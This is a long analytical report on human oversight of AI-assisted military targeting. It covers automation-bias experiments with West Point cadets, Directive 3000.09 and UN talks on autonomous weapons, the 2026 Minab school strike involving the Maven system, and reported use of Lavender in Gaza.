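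The chair also stated for the record, according to a United Nations transcript of the final day, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A platform may normally wait for an officer's approval before it sends target data directly to an aircraft or missile. If a setting can remove that step, and the aircraft or missile can then attack without its own operator, the combination may qualify as an autonomous weapon even while officers still approve every strike. A headquarters that keeps its advisory software technically separate from weapons has a stronger case that the software only gives advice.

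A sensible test would be whether the software identifies or ranks targets. That would include Maven's nomination tools and exclude the weather forecast. States can apply this test before they agree on the treaty, because Article 36 does not stop them from reviewing more than it requires. Keeping a review current is harder. Under the December draft, states should review changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon selects targets, and a military that installs new models within 30 days of release would have to decide every few weeks whether a change qualifies.

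### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It requires realistic testing, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

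Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons that could use lethal force, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a ship's crew from missile attack.

The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to a program that drafts plans or summarises reports. It is less clear whether it applies to target nomination. The directive's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons includes those that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank the ones the operator has selected. Maven does similar things, but it is a separate platform connected to many weapons. A lawyer could argue that the platform is part of a weapon system once it sends coordinates directly to an aircraft, or that it remains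 an intelligence tool because the pilot still releases the missile. If it were part of a weapon system, the rules on testing, understandable controls and training would apply, but not the senior review, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update and that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, so it appears that no revision had settled the question by then. The January 2026 AI strategy may matter more in practice, because the directive is not a statute and the strategy's Barrier Removal Board could waive it. The board cannot waive the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

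### Pledges and unfinished talks

The document that addresses command software most directly is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. Its definition of military AI explicitly includes decision-support systems. It says states should train those who use such systems, or approve their use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make sound judgements in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration also calls for steps such as legal reviews of military AI, whether or not the software is a weapon. It is a political pledge that creates no legal obligation, and it has no inspectors to check whether states keep it.

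The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which makes decisions by consensus. The December 2025 draft said that states "should" train personnel in the limits of autonomous functions and "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Both provisions concerned autonomous weapons, so they would apply to an officer who approves nominations only if the software counted as part of such a weapon.

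The December wording should not be treated as agreed text. A week after the experts adopted their report, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The chair described the result more favourably, as requiring control and human judgement, with measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

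The word order was also contentious. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns, but on the last day Türkiye's delegate used the phrase "control and human judgment". A government could read that wording as allowing software to exercise control while a person supplies judgement at some earlier stage.

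States also differ on how much of the text repeats existing law. The ICRC (2026) reads the ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as an application of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks, so to that extent the ban is already binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and that even "must" referred only to duties each state already had. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes.

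The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules, although seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on them. Governments instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Until they conclude and ratify one, a commander's legal duties remain what they were before the talks began.

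The understanding between the United States and China is an even weaker commitment. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another that it meant "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version does not mention individual strikes once an operation has begun. Under either version, an officer who approved a thousand targets as a single list could count as the human involved.

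These terms come from Bessent's spoken remarks, and neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, the White House put in writing that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was also only a political commitment, but other governments could quote its terms.

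## How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

The law of war and the political pledges on military AI rely on officers to notice when software gives them bad advice. Few experiments have measured how often soldiers do notice. The most direct one took place in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

### Ten aircraft at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants used a guide to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly hidden. In the five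 harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could confirm the answer by eye.

After answering, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

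Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check that advice. They counted switching to the wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to the AI's correct answer as algorithm aversion.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
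| "Rejected" correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row understate how often wrong advice misled people. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The actual totals are close to those numbers, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, the chance that people followed it when it was wrong is roughly double the figure in the table.

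In a further analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The estimated chance of following the advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

The third row is harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the cadets "rejected" its advice in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. Many had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change, since distrust on that scale is implausible. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

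Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice, which allows a rough correction. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, about 199 of the 229 "rejections" came from people who already agreed with the AI, and cadets who had started with a wrong answer refused good advice about half the time. On the same assumption, members of the public, who were right 52 per cent of the time during practice, refused good advice about four times in five when they had started with a wrong answer. The time limit probably made the cadets' first answers worse than during practice, which would narrow this gap. Even so, the nearly equal rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

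Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. Neither factor affected the young members of the public. Heeding the test record is sensible if the record is accurate, but in the experiment the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions. A headquarters that overstates how thoroughly it has tested a model could therefore mislead the officers who pay the most attention to testing.

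### Did training make the difference?

The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, and West Point had made people and machines its theme for the academic year. Defense One (2026) wrote that the theme and other efforts "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues suggest that education and training helped but say they cannot prove it. The experiment compared cadets with civilians rather than trained cadets with untrained ones, and the cadets and civilians differed in several ways besides training.

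The most important difference is skill at the task. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer, so changing it on advice is not necessarily misplaced trust. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which supports their interpretation. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of skill.

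The groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By 2025, many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is sound, but the second is less convincing for people under 25, who have taken up chatbots faster than most.

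Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course total. Cadets who volunteer for so small a reward may be more conscientious than their classmates.

In the adjusted analysis, neither background in AI nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the reason the cadets did better. Other possible reasons are military training in general, selection by a competitive academy, or greater motivation to tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. A study could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course now or later, and testing both groups before the second group starts the course.

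The experiment also covered only errors of commission, not errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The Minab school strike may be an example of an error of omission. Results from pictures of aircraft may not apply to a language model's summary of forty reports.

### Fifty mistakes in a thousand

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. At the adjusted rates from West Point, reviewers like the cadets would abandon a correct judgement to follow the system in about four of those 50 cases (50 × 0.083), and reviewers like the public would do so in about nine (50 × 0.182).

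These figures leave out every case in which a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, because the participant had nothing to switch to. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets would agree from the start with 23 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or about 12 of the 50, and the public with 48 per cent, or 24. In total, cadets would then accept about 16 wrong recommendations and the public about 33. On these assumptions, most of the failures come from shared mistakes, which a reviewer cannot prevent by being more sceptical of computers.

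Shared mistakes could be even more common in a headquarters. The cadets looked at the aircraft for themselves, whereas an officer checking the flour warehouse may have only the outdated database entry that caused the software's mistake. Everyone in the experiment also had to answer before hearing the advice. An officer at an approval screen normally sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion to compare it with.

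### A little knowledge and a very good machine

The public sample came from an earlier, larger experiment with the same aircraft task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. They measured how often people changed their answer after AI advice, right or wrong, and compared this with each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it.

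People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while those who know a little think they understand it before they have learned how it fails.

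The differences are modest, and the top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Switching often was not necessarily a mistake, because half the advice was good. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people with different amounts of knowledge but taught them nothing, so they did not test whether a short course would move someone along the curve. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an hour's introduction to AI is a safe first step, because it could remove an officer's wariness without supplying the knowledge that should replace it.

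People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to see, and less often if they had done well in practice. Some of this is reasonable, because advice is more useful to someone who is unsure. But it also means that people rely on software most in the cases they are least able to check.

A very accurate system can also weaken checking, because a reviewer who has found no mistakes in a month has little reason to expect one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

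A more accurate system can let through as many mistakes as a less accurate one if its users pay less attention. If reviewers miss 18 per cent of the mistakes made by the system with 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, nine get through. If a better version makes only 20 mistakes, but its users have come to trust it and miss half of them, ten get through. The better version may still be worth having, since it also gives more correct advice, but testing the software alone would show a 60 per cent reduction in errors without showing that slightly more of them get past its users. The West Point experiment provides little evidence about this danger, because its advice was wrong half the time. Officers who use a system that is right 95 times in 100 may well catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the cadets did.

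### What officers trust

In surveys, senior officers are not generally eager to defer to machines. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems for use in a major war. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, and each rated nine systems with randomly varied features.

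On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Risk to civilians had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 for systems expected to cause the most civilian deaths. Officers also trusted AI more if it was subject to international regulation. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

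In November 2023 Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when the system contributed a lot to the mission. This is consistent with the West Point result, because a cadet may accept that a useful system makes mistakes and still check each answer. But it suggests that junior officers could be willing to work with error rates their commanders would reject.

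Officers who distrust a system may still use it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another survey from October 2023, in which officers supported AI for battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. Such an officer might check the software carefully or simply go along with it. The survey does not show which, because it asked officers about their attitudes and did not test whether they could find mistakes.

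Experiments closer to real targeting have also found distrust of AI. *Black Box Warfare*, a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports no evidence of automation bias and warns against reading too much into a single study.

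That warning is needed because the study compared advice from a person with advice from a program. An officer who approved every strike, whichever of them proposed it, would show no preference for machines but would also catch no mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a computer's judgement to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they examine either one properly.

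Trainee officers in Australia seem to have ignored software labels in one experiment. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports that 81 of them played a gunner covering a patrol by remote control. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an object detector produces, either right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly.

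The experiment therefore detected no harm from wrong labels and no benefit from correct ones, even where participants needed help. In one set of clips, they made many more wrong choices when the approaching person held a camera instead of a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had warned all participants that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led them to disregard the labels. The trainees could also see the person for themselves, and people tend to trust what they see. A commander reading a target nomination usually cannot see the target. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

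### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of favouring the automatic settings made it worse.

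Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. They find that the Army's procedures leaned towards trusting the system, while the Navy's leaned towards trusting people. A soldier who follows a crew drill that defaults to the machine may have no personal bias towards it, so testing that soldier alone with pictures of aircraft would not reveal the problem. Somebody higher up had built it into the procedure.

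The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was a fighter descending to attack and fired two missiles. The first official account repeated the mistake. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, but investigators found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

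Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present the Vincennes case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the investigation found that the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Misreading correct data is not the same as deciding to distrust it, although fear of an attack may have influenced what the crew thought they saw.

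To prevent a repeat, the crew needed to learn how reliable the system was if they had distrusted it, or needed a display that clearly showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending if they had misread it. The Pentagon's response fits the second explanation better. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the devices that show critical information about approaching targets, and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

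Telling the *Vincennes* crew to trust their computer more might have saved the airliner, but telling the Patriot crews the same thing would have made matters worse. Both crews needed a quick way to check their beliefs against other evidence, such as the aircraft's climb or its radio response.

### Designs and procedures that reduce error

The most effective design measures make people think about an answer and verify it independently, according to a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite. For example, a headquarters could follow the order used at West Point and have officers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. Any disagreement would then be on record, and the headquarters could send it to a second officer.

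Suppose 50 of every thousand recommendations are wrong. If reviewers' first judgements are right 77 per cent of the time, they will initially disagree with about 38 of the 50 wrong recommendations and about 218 of the 950 right ones. The second officer would then have about 257 cases to examine. That is a lot of work for 38 mistakes, but much less than checking everything twice, and it would also prevent the first officer from rejecting some correct recommendations. The 12 or so mistakes that the first officer and the system both make would still get through, because only a source that neither has used can expose them.

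Explanations help less reliably. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about a recommendation made people less averse to it and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful in judging it. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that explanations that are simplistic or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The content of an explanation probably matters a good deal. An officer shown a dated photograph of the warehouse has something to check, while a fluent paragraph on why the building is probably a depot mainly gives reasons to agree.

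A system can also show alternatives to its conclusion. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out the alternatives and gives the commander a single best target to approve. It proposes that doctrine specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. In the warehouse example, the screen might read "ammunition store or food warehouse", with the evidence for each. An officer who saw that night-time lorries fitted both explanations would know to look for evidence that fitted only one.

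Warnings alone are a weak remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts for drivers who stopped paying attention to its driver-assistance system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the update came without training and that drivers could ignore its instructions. The US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. The same researchers conclude from the record of Airbus and Boeing that even highly trained pilots rely too much on automation when an interface is confusing. They recommend keeping a design consistent and clearly telling existing users about any changes. That advice is hard to follow in a headquarters whose language model may change every few weeks, but the approval screen doesn't have to change each time the model does.

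A headquarters can also measure how well its own staff catch mistakes by planting nominations it knows to be wrong among the real ones, then removing them before any order goes out. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The planted errors also keep people looking for mistakes, which they might stop doing if a very accurate system rarely made any.

As with tests of a model, a short run without misses is weak evidence. An officer who catches all ten planted errors could still be missing about a quarter of all errors. Pooling results across a whole shift would give useful information much sooner. In some planted files, the only error should be an omission, such as a clinic missing from the map, so that the test covers this kind of error too.

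## What have recent wars shown about the oversight of AI in targeting?

Experiments can measure how often people catch planted mistakes, but they reproduce little of the pace and pressure of a war such as the 2026 US campaign in Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that campaign with the help of the Maven Smart System. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Klare reports a White House figure of over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

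These numbers count the targets hit but don't show how many of them the software found. Many were fixed sites on lists that people had compiled over decades. The numbers are also weak evidence of results. According to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If Feldstein is right, the last few hundred strikes may have brought little military gain, which would weaken the usual excuse for checking targets hurriedly.

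One of the first day's targets was a primary school.

### How American forces came to strike a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. The available information comes from satellite images, Iranian witnesses and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

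In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg investigation. The American target database still listed the building as part of a military site.

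In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years late.

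The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and the painted playground were already visible. The age of the imagery would then explain only part of the mistake, because someone could have recognised a school in it.

Both the old database and its replacement carried warnings that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to 袁 (2026) in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's July report. By this account, senior Pentagon officials pressed for targets in the last days before the war, and analysts short of time first updated the entries for mobile targets that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority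 entries were still out of date when the war began.

Putting the launchers first was sensible, because a launcher can move within the hour and kill somebody. But commanders could have postponed strikes on fixed sites with expired entries, such as naval bases, until an analyst had looked at them. In most cases the delay would have been only a few days.

The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent on Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

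CENTCOM officers then set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's older data against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a separate review of the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this review on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

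The missiles hit late in the morning of 28 February. The school had decided to close early after news of the war, and teachers were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles, while Iranian officials say there were three. A Red Crescent doctor cited by Airwars said the second hit the area around a prayer room where the principal had gathered a group of pupils.

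Iranian state media have reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, but 168 was probably the early figure for everyone killed. The prosecutor of Minab county treated it that way in April, when a detailed investigation lowered the total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Rescuers could not identify about 40 per cent of the bodies at first, which helps explain the early overcount. Airwars has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Higher figures, such as the 175 that many American reports gave in March, came from Iranian authorities in the first days.

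### Did people rely on Maven to notice?

Accounts of what caused the mistake differ mainly over the software's role. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a close comparison of images would have revealed the school. Officials told the New York Times that Claude, the language model then used in Maven, did not create targets. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, notes that officials considered an AI error unlikely.

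Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's review, gave a longer list of causes that included too much reliance on AI. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing on Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

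All of these people could be right about the part they describe. A person made the original entry, and no algorithm mistook a school for a barracks. If staff then skipped a check because they believed the software was doing it, they made an error of omission. It would be an unusual one, because Maven apparently had no alarm for old data, and the staff would have been relying on it for a check that its maker says was never Maven's job.

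Each source also has interests that may shape its account. Palantir has a product to sell, and officials may prefer to blame software or colleagues. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, before investigators had submitted their findings. The later Bloomberg account deserves more weight on what staff expected, because it comes from people close to the interviews. But its evidence doesn't support the headline of Erfan's summary, in which the Pentagon blames AI, because the officials also listed old intelligence and staff cuts.

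The reports don't establish whether officers saw warnings that the data was old. CNN's sources said the platform used for developing targets had built-in alerts about old data, while Bloomberg's said staff waited for a flag from Maven that never appeared. The alerts may have stayed in the databases without reaching the Maven screen, so that an officer who looked only at Maven saw no warning. That would call for a change to the software. Or officers may have seen the alerts and gone ahead on a commander's decision, which would be a failure of command that no interface could have corrected. The Pentagon's interviews with those involved presumably establish which happened.

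### Mistake or crime?

Just Security argues that the Minab strike broke the duty to take every feasible precaution more clearly than it broke any other rule on attack. The site was fixed, the change was visible in unclassified satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years. Hitting a civilian building also breaches the rule of distinction on its face, although the United States holds that an attacker who makes a reasonable, good-faith mistake has complied with that rule.

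A rough calculation supports the view that more checking was feasible. If comparing an old image with a new one takes five minutes, doing so for 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. The real task was larger, because planners prepare more targets than they strike on the first day, and the analysts were already overworked. Even so, the checking required little effort compared with the campaign as a whole.

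Lawyers disagree about whether anybody committed a war crime. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which an outdated database entry does not show. It argues that a more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code, for which prosecutors need to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. They would still have to identify who had that duty, which could be hard when an analyst in one agency saw the change, another agency kept the entry and a separate headquarters used it.

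The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes the opposite view. It says the failure to take precautions was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it is difficult to argue that the people who chose the target did not at least consciously accept the risk of attacking civilians.

The commanders' liability depends largely on what they knew. Just Security considered it unlikely that they could be liable for their subordinates' acts unless somebody had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings that CNN later described were about old entries in general and did not identify this one as a school. But a commander who waives the check on many old entries should expect at least one to be wrong, even without knowing which. If only one military building in 200 changes its use each year, the chance that at least one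 of fifty entries left unchecked for ten years is wrong is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. Whether accepting such a risk amounts to intent is a long-standing dispute about recklessness, which the Minab case does not resolve.

Another legal question, raised by Just Security, is whether anybody reassessed the site after the first missile hit and before the second, since survivors were sheltering inside. Accounts of the timing differ. A teacher who survived put the gap at less than a minute, and a pupil put it at a few seconds. Other accounts describe the principal moving children and telephoning parents between the explosions, although some of those calls may have been the earlier ones about closing the school. If the gap was under a minute, nobody could have reviewed the damage in time, and the decision to examine would be the original one to aim several missiles at the building.

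### What changed afterwards

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to Bloomberg, as quoted by Erfan. It is also meant to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some CENTCOM staff had thought they already had a similar function.

The function should help if it searches beyond the target database. Some targeting experts quoted in The Decoder want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That would probably have worked in Minab, where even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters reporting cited by Albergotti.

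Staff may check less themselves now that the function exists, and no published data show how often it misses a change of use. A better alert also would not stop commanders from overriding it. A stricter design would block any target nomination based on expired data until a named officer recorded a reason for proceeding. Officers under pressure might routinely write "urgent" as the reason, but an investigator could at least see who had done so.

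The change to Maven also does not fix the shortage of people for targeting work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm in what they buy, and so don't get them.

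### Did early Maven reduce harm in Somalia?

A single disaster can't show whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's attempt to examine a longer record, American strikes in Somalia. Maven arrived in December 2017 at the country's Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Its developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

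Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased when Maven was introduced, and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. The second conclusion is safer because information about which strikes Maven aided is still classified. Outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, so they have to rely on how the record changed around the time it was introduced.

At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose over the next two years. More strikes can harm more civilians even if each one is less likely to do so. For example, if one strike in ten harms civilians, 20 strikes produce two such incidents. If the rate falls to one in 16 but the number of strikes rises to 48, there are three.

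That example doesn't rule out that the software contributed to the harm. If Maven helps a force strike more often, the additional incidents are partly a result of using it. The total number of incidents matters to the people who live under the strikes, while an officer deciding whether to trust the tool needs to know the rate per strike. The American military has the records needed to calculate both. Until it releases them, the evidence from Somalia is a reason to doubt promises that AI will protect civilians, but only weak evidence that AI harmed them.

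### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known dispute about human review concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza after October 2023. Lavender rated people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

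The officers also said that the army approved Lavender for wide use after a manual check of several hundred names found it right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. Checking for a man's voice or name catches the mistake only if the person is a woman. It would not rule out a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone, two of the kinds of error the officers described.

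Israel's military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

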